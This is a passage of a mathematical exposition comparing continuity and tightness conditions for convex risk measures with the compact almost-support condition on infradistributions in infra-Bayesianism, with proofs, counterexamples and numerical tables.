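Continuity from below is the corresponding condition for rising payoffs: if fₙ rises to f, then ρ(fₙ) falls to ρ(f). For a convex risk measure, this is the stronger of the two. To see why, let hₙ fall to 0. Since f is the midpoint of f + hₙ and f − hₙ, convexity gives

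ρ(f) − ρ(f + hₙ) ≤ ρ(f − hₙ) − ρ(f).

Continuity from below makes the right side tend to 0, so the left side, which is never negative, does too.

The worst-case risk measure on the natural numbers, the supremum of the losses over all states, is continuous from above but not from below. A loss of 1 from state n onward has risk 1 for every n, although these losses converge to 0 in every state as n grows. Some payoffs also have no worst countably additive model. If the loss in state k is 1 − 1/k, the risk is 1, but the expected loss under every countably additive probability measure is below 1. Only measures that are finitely but not countably additive, such as a Banach limit, give an expected loss of 1.

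Jouini and colleagues show that these two failures always occur together. Suppose that ρ has the Fatou property and that L¹(P) is separable, meaning that it has a countable dense subset. Then the following are equivalent:

- ρ is continuous from below;
- ρ(fₙ) → ρ(f) for every bounded sequence that converges almost surely (the Lebesgue property);
- every finitely additive measure with a finite penalty is countably additive;
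- for every c, the set of measures with α(μ) ≤ c is weakly compact in L¹(P), if we identify measures with their densities;
- for every payoff f, some countably additive μ attains the supremum in the representation.

Weak compactness here amounts to uniform integrability, which means that an event with a small enough probability under P must have a small probability under every μ in the sublevel set. Suppose this fails, so that there are events Eₙ with P(Eₙ) ≤ 1/2ⁿ and measures μₙ with penalty at most c > 0 and μₙ(Eₙ) ≥ a > 0. Let Dₙ be the union of Eₙ and all later events, and consider a position that loses 2c/a on Dₙ and nothing elsewhere. Its expected loss under μₙ is at least 2c, so its risk is at least c. Since P(Dₙ) tends to 0, these payoffs rise to 0 almost surely while their risks stay at least c, so ρ is not continuous from below.

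Compactness implies that a worst model exists, by the same argument as on a compact state space, because only models with penalty at most 2‖f‖ + 1 can matter for f. The converse is harder and relies on a variant of James's theorem, which characterises weakly compact sets as those on which every continuous linear functional attains its supremum.

Average value at risk passes the test, because every measure μ in its dual set satisfies μ(E) ≤ P(E)/λ for every event E. The entropic risk measure also passes. If fₙ rises to f, then log P(e^(−fₙ)) falls to log P(e^(−f)) by bounded convergence, so the sets of measures with bounded relative entropy are weakly compact.

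The existence of a worst model also matters in computation. Krätschmer (2007), in *On σ−additive robust representation of convex risk measures for unbounded financial positions*, points out that the usual optimisation algorithms assume a solution exists, and that checking continuity from below is one way to verify this.

### Law-invariant risk measures

Most risk measures used in practice are law-invariant, meaning that they depend only on the distribution of a payoff under P. Jouini and colleagues proved that every law-invariant convex risk measure on L^∞(P) has the Fatou property if L²(P) is separable and P has no atoms (every event of positive probability can be split into less probable parts).

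The main idea is to average f over rearrangements of the states. We divide the states into N equally likely pieces so that f is nearly constant on almost all of them. Rearranging the pieces does not change the distribution of f, so every rearrangement has the same risk ρ(f). By convexity, the average of all N! rearrangements has risk at most ρ(f), and for large N this average is nearly equal to the constant P(f). Hence ρ(P(f)) ≤ ρ(f). The same argument within each cell of a finite partition π shows that ρ(f^π) ≤ ρ(f), where f^π equals the average of f on each cell.

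Jouini and colleagues finish the proof in the dual space, but an argument that Chen, Gao and Xanthos (2018), in *The Strong Fatou Property of Risk Measures*, use for more general payoffs becomes very short here. Let bounded payoffs fₙ converge to f almost surely. The averages of fₙ converge in each cell, and there are finitely many cells, so fₙ^π converges uniformly to f^π. Therefore

ρ(f^π) = lim ρ(fₙ^π) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ).

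If π groups states finely enough by the value of f, then f^π is within ε of f everywhere, and the Lipschitz condition gives ρ(f) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ) + ε.

The theorem fails for some measures with atoms. Suppose the states are the natural numbers and P gives state k the probability 2/3^k. Different sets of states have different probabilities, because no two ternary expansions that use only the digits 0 and 2 give the same number. So the distribution of a payoff determines the payoff, and every risk measure, including −LIM, is law-invariant.

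Under the conditions of the theorem, every law-invariant convex risk measure is also a worst case over penalised mixtures of average value at risk at different levels. Shigeo Kusuoka had proved this for coherent risk measures, explicitly assuming the Fatou property. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) still assumes the property for bounded payoffs and cites the theorem as a simple way to verify that it holds.

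A law-invariant risk measure need not be continuous from below, and the worst-case risk measure is a counterexample. Continuity from below requires the mixtures whose penalties stay below any given bound to put uniformly little weight on levels near zero, where average value at risk approaches the worst case.

### Bounded measurable payoffs without a reference measure

A crisp belief that allows every bit sequence with zeros in the even places has no natural reference measure, since it contains the point mass on each of uncountably many sequences. Without a reference measure P, continuity from above is still necessary for a countably additive representation but no longer sufficient.

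Let the state space be the interval from 0 to 1. A set is meagre if countably many closed sets with no interior cover it. Let ρ(f) be the smallest c such that the loss −f is at most c outside some meagre set. Then ρ is a coherent risk measure. It is continuous from above because a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so if every fₙ in a decreasing sequence loses at most c outside a meagre set, the limit does too.

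Any measure μ with a finite penalty must give every meagre set M probability zero, since for every t > 0 a position that loses t on M has risk 0 and expected loss tμ(M). But every countably additive probability measure gives some meagre set positive probability. If a single point has positive probability, that point is such a set. Otherwise, we can surround each rational number with an open interval so small that the total probability of the intervals is below 1/2. The remaining points form a closed set with no interior, which is therefore meagre, and its probability is above 1/2. So every countably additive probability measure has an infinite penalty, just as for the Banach limit.

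The earlier proof fails at the Krein–Šmulian step. Nendel notes that continuity from above still gives weak lower semicontinuity along sequences, but the duality theorem needs it along nets, which generalise sequences by allowing uncountable index sets. Krätschmer studies a Fatou property for nets and finds it too strong. The risk measure −P(f) violates it when P is a probability measure on the real line with a density. One net that shows this consists of the payoffs that are 0 on a finite set and 1 outside it. As the finite sets grow, the payoffs converge pointwise to 0, but each has risk −1.

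On a countable state space, the problem does not arise, because one can choose a P that gives every state positive probability. The theorem for L^∞(P) then covers all bounded payoffs.

Countably additive probabilities are enough on any space if the risk measure is continuous from below. Krätschmer (2005) proved the converse in *Robust representation of convex risk measures by probability measures*, completing a result of Föllmer and Schied. For bounded measurable payoffs, continuity from below holds exactly when every payoff has a countably additive worst model. According to Nendel, continuity from below also implies that a reference measure exists.

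### Bounded continuous payoffs

The example with meagre sets depends on discontinuous payoffs. If f is continuous and its loss exceeds c somewhere, then its loss exceeds c on a nonempty open set, and no such subset of the interval is meagre. For continuous payoffs, ρ(f) is therefore the largest loss, which equals the maximum expected loss over point masses.

Something similar happens on every Polish space X if payoffs belong to C_b(X), as in the December version of infra-Bayesianism. The directions are easy to confuse because the theorems concern increasing convex functionals F. Setting F(g) = ρ(−g) gives the following translation.

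| Payoffs | Risk measure ρ | Value functional h = −ρ | Delbaen's F |
|---|---|---|---|
| fₙ falls to f | continuity from above: ρ(fₙ) rises to ρ(f) | h(fₙ) falls to h(f) | upward continuity |
| fₙ rises to f | continuity from below: ρ(fₙ) falls to ρ(f) | h(fₙ) rises to h(f) | downward continuity |

Nendel also uses increasing functionals, so "from below" in Nendel's paper corresponds to "from above" for ρ. Barrieu and El Karoui work with ρ but name each condition after the movement of the risk instead of the payoff, which reverses the names again.

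By Delbaen's theorem, which earlier gave a representation without tangents, upward continuity of F is sufficient for a representation by countably additive measures, and by monotone convergence it is also necessary. So a convex risk measure on C_b(X) has a representation by countably additive probability measures exactly when it is continuous from above. Delbaen's theorem does not assume cash-additivity, so it also covers functionals whose measures have total masses other than 1. Delbaen first proved the cash-additive case in *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022), answering a question Xinpeng Li asked in 2014.

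The proof first embeds the Polish space X as a dense subset of a compact metric space K. This is possible for every Polish space, and the rest of K is a union of countably many compact sets. On K all the measures are countably additive, but some may put mass outside X. For example, if X is the natural numbers, K can be X with an added point ∞, and a Banach limit then acts on convergent sequences as a point mass at ∞.

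Let L be one of the compact sets outside X, and let φ be a continuous function that equals 1 on L and lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere, without reaching 1. On X, the powers φ^j fall to 0 as j grows, but on L they remain 1. Suppose that ρ(f) depended on models that put at least ε on L, in the sense that all other models gave at most ρ(f) − δ. Add kφ^j to f, with kε ≥ δ. This lowers the expected loss by at least δ under every model with mass ε or more on L, so

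ρ(f + kφ^j) ≤ ρ(f) − δ for every j.

But f + kφ^j decreases to f on X as j → ∞, so this contradicts continuity from above. Models that put mass less than ε on L are therefore enough. By Baire's theorem, countably many dense open sets in a complete metric space have a dense intersection, so we can impose this bound for every ε and every L at once. The remaining models have no mass outside X.

By Delbaen's second theorem, F satisfies the stronger condition, downward continuity, exactly when all the sublevel sets of its conjugate are weak\* compact. Convergence of measures now means that the integral of every bounded continuous payoff converges. The sublevel sets are already closed and bounded, so by Prokhorov's theorem each is compact exactly when it is tight. As in L^∞(P), downward continuity is also equivalent to every payoff having a worst model.

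On the real line, for example, the risk measure

ρ(f) = sup over x of (−f(x) − |x|)

is continuous from below. Its minimal penalty is the expected value of |x| under μ. If this is at most c, the probability that |x| exceeds r is at most c/r, so each sublevel set is tight. Without the term |x|, ρ is the supremum of all losses. Every probability measure then has penalty 0, and since these measures are not tight, continuity from below fails.

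Weak\* compactness for continuous payoffs is weaker than weak compactness in L¹(P), and Delbaen shows the difference with the worst-case risk measure on a compact space. This risk measure is continuous from below for continuous payoffs but lacks the Lebesgue property. On [0, 1], let fₙ be a downward spike that reaches −1 at 1/n and is 0 outside (0, 2/n). The payoffs converge pointwise to 0, but each has risk 1. In L^∞(P), one could replace fₙ by the infimum of fₙ and all later payoffs to get a rising sequence, but here that infimum need not be continuous.

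In 2015, Cheridito and colleagues proved part of this for functionals on very general spaces of payoffs. In terms of ρ, they show that continuity from below gives a representation with a worst model, and that any countably additive representation gives continuity from above. The example with meagre sets shows that continuity from above does not give a representation on every space of payoffs. According to Nendel, whether it does for continuous payoffs on general Polish spaces remained open for almost a decade. Nendel's theorem also covers functionals that are not convex. For any monotone functional on C_b(X), continuity from above in the sense of ρ is equivalent to lower semicontinuity in the mixed topology. This is surprising because sequences do not usually determine semicontinuity in a topology that no metric generates.

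### Other spaces of payoffs

*Set Risk Measures* (Righi, Horta and Moresco, 2024) applies the same methods to sets of positions, assigning one capital requirement to each set. These sets do not form a linear space, but the convex ones correspond to continuous functions on the unit ball of the dual of L^∞(P). The strict topology, of which the mixed topology is an example, then gives a representation by probability measures on that ball.

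Karlholm, Moresco and Righi (2026), in *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces*, consider payoffs that are Lipschitz functions of the state and equal 0 in a reference state. The only constant payoff of this kind is 0, so they replace cash with an instrument whose payoff grows at least in proportion to the distance from the reference state. Their space of payoffs is again the dual of a Banach space. Under a mild boundedness condition, the Fatou property for sequences with a common Lipschitz bound is equivalent to weak lower semicontinuity. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) combines a convex risk measure with an uncertainty set and obtains a countably additive representation if both satisfy a Fatou condition.

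Chen and colleagues report that the Fatou property can be too weak for unbounded payoffs. On some Orlicz spaces, which can contain such payoffs, a convex functional can have the property without the expected weak lower semicontinuity. They use a stronger version that applies to all norm-bounded sequences. The two versions are equivalent for law-invariant functionals on Orlicz spaces.

### Compact spaces

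If X is a compact metric space and payoffs are continuous, every convex risk measure has a countably additive representation and a worst model for every payoff. No continuity condition is needed beyond the three axioms.

The Riesz representation theorem provides the measures, because it identifies the continuous linear functionals on C(X) with the countably additive signed measures. Dini's theorem provides the continuity. Suppose that fₙ falls to f, with all payoffs continuous. For any ε > 0, the sets where fₙ − f ≥ ε are closed, shrink as n grows, and have no point in common. In a compact space, one of them must then be empty, so fₙ converges uniformly to f. The Lipschitz condition gives

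|ρ(fₙ) − ρ(f)| ≤ ‖fₙ − f‖ → 0,

and the same argument works for rising payoffs. So ρ is continuous both from above and from below. The worst model exists because the probability measures on X form a weak\* compact set.

When the point ∞ is added to the natural numbers, the Banach limit acts on continuous payoffs as a point mass at ∞. The payoffs "1 from n onward" now also equal 1 at ∞. As n grows, they decrease to a payoff that is 1 at ∞ and 0 elsewhere, rather than to 0, and this limit is not continuous.

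This result is automatic only when X is compact. A metric space that is not compact contains a sequence of distinct points x₁, x₂, … with no convergent subsequence, and ρ(f) = −LIM f(xₖ) is a coherent risk measure on C_b(X) without a countably additive representation. The December version excludes such functionals by requiring infradistributions to have compact almost-support, and the August version does so by assuming that X is compact.

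Allowing unbounded payoffs can also force the measures to be supported on a compact set. Delbaen proved that if an increasing convex functional is finite for every continuous function on a Polish space, bounded or not, then it depends only on the function's values on a fixed compact set. Otherwise there would be measures with finite penalties that put mass near a sequence of points x₁, x₂, … with no convergent subsequence. A continuous loss with a high enough peak near each of these points would have infinite risk.

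## Does the infra-Bayesian compactness condition match those for risk measures?

On a noncompact state space, a convex risk measure need not be continuous from above or from below. Infradistributions must satisfy compact almost-support, which is stronger than both conditions.

Recall that compact almost-support requires, for every ε > 0, a compact set C with

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖ whenever the payoffs f and g agree on C.

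Kosoy and Appel call any closed set C with this property an ε-almost-support of h. For example, if h is the expectation under a probability measure with mass 0.01 outside C, two payoffs that agree on C and differ by at most 100 elsewhere have expected values at most 1 apart. The condition is modelled on the fact that any single probability measure on a Polish space has all but ε of its mass in some compact set. In Kosoy and Appel's view, the condition rules out too much Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty an agent can't attach probabilities to.

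### The tails of the measures

The corresponding condition for the set H is projected compactness. By Prokhorov's theorem, this means the measures in H have bounded total mass and are tight, meaning that for every ε > 0, a single compact set contains all but ε of each measure's mass. The textbook theorem covers only probability measures, but Delbaen notes that the proof for bounded families of nonnegative measures is almost the same.

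The bound on total mass corresponds to the Lipschitz condition. Tightness corresponds to compact almost-support because, for each ε, a closed set C is an ε-almost-support of h if and only if every measure in H has mass at most ε outside C.

Both directions use arguments from the proof of the duality theorem. If every measure in H has mass at most ε outside C, changing a payoff only outside C changes h by at most ε times the size of the change. Conversely, if C is an ε-almost-support, any payoff between 0 and 1 that vanishes on C has integral at most ε under every measure in H. This applies to k times the distance to C, capped at 1. As k grows, this payoff rises to 1 at every point outside C, so every measure in H has mass at most ε outside C.

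Kosoy and Appel's proof of this part is similar but also uses directional derivatives. It is sound apart from two slips in wording. Near the end, it bounds the mass "to" the compact set, which should be the mass outside the set. The definition also requires the measures to be relatively compact in the space of probability measures. Taken literally, this would make every infradistribution cash-additive and exclude min(2μ(f), 1), whose set contains the measures 2μ and 0. The proof works with bounded masses and small tails, so the intended space must be that of all finite nonnegative measures.

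The case ε = 0 settles a point that Kosoy and Appel left open. They call a closed set a support of h if h gives the same value to any two payoffs that agree on it. They prove that every infradistribution has a smallest support, and say they are fairly sure that it is the closure of the union of the supports of its measures. By the equivalence above, a closed set is a support of h exactly when no measure in H has mass outside it, and the smallest such set is the closure of that union. This argument uses only the representation by countably additive measures, so continuity from above is enough. Without such a representation, a smallest support may not exist. For a Banach limit, the set {n, n+1, …} is a support for every n, but no number belongs to all of these sets.

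### One compact set for every penalty

Suppose now that h is cash-additive, with minimal penalty α. The measures in H are then the probability measures with finite penalty, and the two theories impose the following conditions:

- compact almost-support: the set of all μ with α(μ) < ∞ is tight;
- continuity from below: for every number c, the set of all μ with α(μ) ≤ c is tight.

The second condition allows the compact set that contains most of the mass to grow with c, but the first does not, so compact almost-support implies continuity from below.

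If ρ is coherent, α takes only the values 0 and ∞, so all its sublevel sets are equal and the two conditions coincide. A crisp functional has compact almost-support exactly when the coherent risk measure −h is continuous from below. The conditions can differ only if α takes arbitrarily large finite values.

Föllmer and Knispel describe a tightness condition for risk measures in terms of payoffs. Let λ1_K be the payoff that is λ on the set K and 0 elsewhere. The condition requires an increasing sequence of compact sets Kₙ such that ρ(λ1_Kₙ) tends to ρ(λ) for every λ ≥ 1. So for a sure payment of any size, losing the payment outside Kₙ barely changes the risk once n is large enough. Cheridito and colleagues allow a different sequence for each λ and call this slightly weaker. For monotone functionals the two versions are equivalent, because the nth set can be the union of the first n sets from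 each of the sequences for λ = 1, 2, …, n. Compact almost-support also requires a single compact set K to give h(λ1_K) ≥ (1 − ε)λ for every λ, however large.

Nendel characterises continuity from below using continuous payoffs only. In the present notation, it holds exactly when for every r and every ε > 0 there are a compact set C and a number M such that

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ M·sup over C of |f − g| + ε

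for all payoffs f and g between −r and r. An infradistribution with Lipschitz constant L satisfies a stronger inequality. Splitting each integral into the part on C and the part outside gives

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ L·sup over C of |f − g| + ε‖f − g‖,

and here the same C works for payoffs of every size. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar inequality with a theorem on continuous selections, but the set H makes that unnecessary.

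The range of a payoff limits the penalties that can affect its value. If μ is a worst model for f, then μ(f) + α(μ) = h(f) ≤ sup f, so α(μ) is at most sup f − inf f. The values of payoffs that vary by at most r therefore depend only on models with penalty at most r, and continuity from below makes the set of these models tight. For cash-additive functionals, continuity from below is thus equivalent to compact almost-support on each bounded range separately.

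### Scaling a payoff up

Multiplying payoffs by a large number t makes every finite penalty negligible. Since

h(tf)/t = inf over (m, b) in H of (m(f) + b/t),

the left side falls, as t grows, to the limit

h_∞(f) = inf of m(f) over all measures m in H.

For cash-additive h, this is the worst expectation over all models with finite penalty. *Risk measures beyond frictionless markets* (2021) calls the convex version the asymptotic function and defines it by its epigraph, the region on or above its graph. This epigraph is the asymptotic cone of the original functional's epigraph.

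The limit also bounds the effect of changing a payoff. Each member of H gives f the value m(g) + b + m(f − g), so

h(f) ≥ h(g) + h_∞(f − g).

A cash-additive h with a countably additive representation has compact almost-support exactly when the coherent risk measure −h_∞ is continuous from below. This follows from Delbaen's lemma that a bounded family of measures is tight if and only if, whenever bounded continuous functions gₙ decrease pointwise to 0, the largest integral of gₙ over the family also tends to 0. For the models with finite penalty, that largest integral is −h_∞(−gₙ), the risk of the payoff −gₙ.

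If the family is tight, Dini's theorem makes gₙ uniformly small on a compact set that contains nearly all the mass, so the integrals tend to 0. For the converse, Delbaen takes a dense sequence of points x₁, x₂, … and a radius δ. Let φₖ be a continuous function between 0 and 1 that equals 1 outside the ball of radius δ around xₖ and is smaller than 1 inside it. The functions

gₙ = (φ₁φ₂⋯φₙ)ⁿ

fall to 0 everywhere, because every point lies in some ball. But gₙ equals 1 outside the first n balls. If the integrals tend to 0, finitely many balls of radius δ therefore contain all but ε of every measure's mass. Repeating this for ever smaller δ, with ε halved each time, and intersecting the resulting unions of closed balls gives a compact set that contains all but 2ε.

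### Three beliefs about a natural number

Let the states be 1, 2, 3 and so on. Compact sets of natural numbers are finite, so compact almost-support requires that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that no model with finite penalty puts mass greater than ε on the states beyond N. Take P(n) = 2^(−n) as the reference measure and consider three cash-additive functionals.

The worst-case functional h(f) = inf f, the earlier example of a functional that has the Fatou property but is not continuous from below, also lacks compact almost-support, because every point mass has penalty 0 and the point masses are not tight. Complete ignorance about a natural number is therefore not an infradistribution, but complete ignorance about an infinite sequence of bits is one, because the space of such sequences is compact.

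The entropic functional h(f) = −log P(e^(−f)) is continuous from below. The point mass at n has penalty n·log 2, so the only point masses with penalty at most 7 are those with n ≤ 10. But every point mass has a finite penalty, so the set of models with finite penalty is not tight.

*Average value at risk* at level λ uses the set of models that multiply each probability by at most 1/λ. Each of these models has mass at most 2^(−N)/λ beyond N, so average value at risk has compact almost-support.

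| | Fatou property | Continuous from below | Compact almost-support | Limit h_∞(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | yes | no | no | inf f |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | inf f |
| Average value at risk | yes | yes | yes | h(f) |

So the three conditions are strictly ordered. The entropic entry in the last column is the large-γ limit given earlier, since h(tf)/t is minus the entropic risk of f with γ = t.

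To see the entropic functional fail, start with the payoff 0 and lower it by 50 in every state beyond n = 10. Under P, these states have a total probability of 2^(−10), less than 0.001, and the expected payoff falls by only 0.05. But

h = −log(1 − 2^(−10) + 2^(−10)·e^50) = −43.07.

The worst model is almost exactly P conditioned on n > 10. Its expected payoff is −50 and its penalty is −log 2^(−10) = 6.93, for a total of −43.07.

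| Loss beyond n = 10 | Fall in h, average value at risk (5%) | Fall in h, entropic | Fall in h, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3.11 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 43.07 | 50 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 93.07 | 100 |

The entropic functional is the least sensitive of the three to the tail when losses are small, but it behaves almost like the worst case when they are large. Moving the cut-off further out only raises the loss at which this happens. If the loss begins after n = 1,000, a loss of 1,400 still lowers h by about 707.

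The same happens with any reference measure P that has some mass outside every compact set. Conditioning P on the outside of a compact set C gives a model with all its mass outside C and the finite penalty −log P(X∖C). The multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, with a normal distribution as the reference measure, are therefore not infradistributions. This exclusion is awkward because they are among the best-known models of doubt about probabilities.

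Truncating the entropic functional makes it an infradistribution. The truncated version, which Föllmer and Knispel study, discards every model whose relative entropy exceeds some number c. This works because the remaining models form a sublevel set, which is tight. With γ = 1, truncation does not change the value of any payoff that varies by at most c, because the discarded models could not have been the worst ones for it. The same truncation of the penalty turns any normalised convex risk measure that is continuous from below into an infradistribution, up to sign. The compact sets may have to be large, though. For c = 2, the set must include the first 297 states to leave at most 1% of every model's mass outside, whereas 11 states are enough for average value at risk at the 5% level.

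### When payoffs lie between 0 and 1

The August 2020 version of infra-Bayesianism assumes that X is compact, so every functional has compact almost-support, with C = X. If we keep its restriction to payoffs between 0 and 1 but let X be any Polish space, the entropic functional now satisfies the condition.

The worst model for f multiplies the probability of x by e^(−f(x))/P(e^(−f)). With f between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator at least 1/e, so the factor is at most e. Call this worst model μ_f, and let g be another payoff between 0 and 1 that agrees with f on C. Then

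h(g) ≤ μ_f(g) + α(μ_f) = h(f) + μ_f(g − f) ≤ h(f) + e·P(X∖C)·‖f − g‖.

Exchanging f and g gives the same bound in the other direction, so C is an ε-almost-support with ε equal to e times the tail probability. When C is the first ten natural numbers, ε is about 0.0027.

If payoffs range over an interval of length L, e^L replaces e in the bound. For an error of at most 0.01, the bound requires the first 9 states when L = 1 and the first 79 when L = 50. This number increases without limit as L grows, which is why no finite set works for all bounded payoffs.

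Using only the models that are worst for some payoff between 0 and 1 gives a new functional. It is defined on all bounded payoffs and agrees with the entropic functional on payoffs between 0 and 1. These models all have densities of at most e, so the new functional is an infradistribution. It falls by 0.13 when the payoff beyond n = 10 drops from 0 to −50, compared with 43.07 for the entropic functional.

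The restricted condition is weaker even than continuity from below. For instance, let

h(f) = min(f(1), 5 + inf of f(n) over n ≥ 2).

For payoffs f with values between 0 and 1, h(f) = f(1), so state 1 alone is a compact support. But a payoff that is 0 before state N and −10 from N onward has the value −5 for every N ≥ 2. These payoffs increase to 0 as N grows, and h(0) = 0, so h is not continuous from below on all bounded payoffs.

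### Tight or uniformly integrable?

Whether a set of measures is compact depends on the topology, and the two theories don't always use the same one. Infra-Bayesianism uses narrow convergence, which requires only that the integral of each bounded continuous payoff converges. When there is a reference measure P, the theorem on continuity from below for risk measures uses weak compactness in L¹(P), where convergence of the densities requires the integral of every bounded measurable payoff to converge.

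For example, the map that sends each continuous payoff f on the interval from 0 to 1 to its minimum is an infradistribution. Its measures are all the probability measures on the interval, which form a narrowly compact set. The point mass at a point where f is smallest is always a worst model.

Now let P be Lebesgue measure and allow all payoffs in L^∞(P). The corresponding functional is the essential infimum, the largest c such that f ≥ c almost everywhere. It equals the minimum if f is continuous. Continuity from below fails on this larger space. Let fₙ be −1 on the interval from 0 to 1/n and 0 elsewhere. These payoffs increase to 0 almost surely, but their essential infimum is always −1. There may also be no worst model. For example, f(x) = x has essential infimum 0, but its expectation is positive under every probability measure with a density.

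The measures responsible have density n on the interval from 0 to 1/n and converge narrowly to the point mass at 0, which has no density. No subsequence of these densities converges weakly in L¹(P). Barrieu and El Karoui cite a criterion of La Vallée-Poussin for recognising such failures. A set of densities is uniformly integrable if some increasing convex function Φ grows faster than linearly and the expected value of Φ(density) is bounded over the set. For the densities n on [0, 1/n], this expected value is at least Φ(n)/n, which is unbounded for every such Φ. A bound on relative entropy, by contrast, meets the criterion, because y·log y grows faster than linearly.

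Both kinds of compactness can be tested with sequences of functions gₙ that decrease to 0. *On the Lebesgue Property of Monotone Convex Functions* proves that a set of densities is relatively weakly compact exactly when, for every such sequence, the supremum of the integrals of gₙ against these densities tends to 0. Delbaen's lemma on tightness uses the same test but only for continuous gₙ. On a compact space, continuous functions that decrease to 0 do so uniformly, so every bounded family of measures passes Delbaen's test. The indicator functions of the intervals from 0 to 1/n decrease to 0 almost surely but not uniformly, so the family of all densities fails the stricter test.

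### Measurable payoffs

Kosoy and Appel considered allowing all bounded measurable payoffs and decided against it. The advantage would be that the agent could condition on any measurable event. With continuous payoffs, it can condition only on events that are both open and closed, or on fuzzy events with a continuous likelihood function, because an update combines the payoff on the observed event with the payoff outside it, and the result has to be continuous.

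They see a drawback in that the duality would then require finitely additive measures. Their example is a nonprincipal ultrafilter, which assigns measure 0 or 1 to every set of natural numbers and 0 to every finite set. They suspect such measures would cause subtle problems throughout the theory, but think the extension could probably be made to work if someone needed it.

The functional extends easily to measurable payoffs, because the measures in H are countably additive and can integrate them. But functionals and sets no longer correspond one to one. Delbaen notes that the extension to bounded Borel payoffs is usually not unique. For example, the minimum of a continuous payoff over the interval from 0 to 1 extends both to the infimum and to the essential infimum. If a payoff is −1 at the point 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, the first extension gives −1 and the second gives 0. The infimum uses all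 probability measures, and the essential infimum uses only those with a density. The first set is the narrow closure of the second, so taking the closure of H can change the value of a measurable payoff, although it never changes the value of a continuous one.

Föllmer and Knispel report that, for bounded measurable payoffs, continuity from below rules out measures that are only finitely additive. But this condition also implies that a reference measure exists, so requiring it would exclude some of infra-Bayesianism's central examples. Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero, for instance, has no reference measure.
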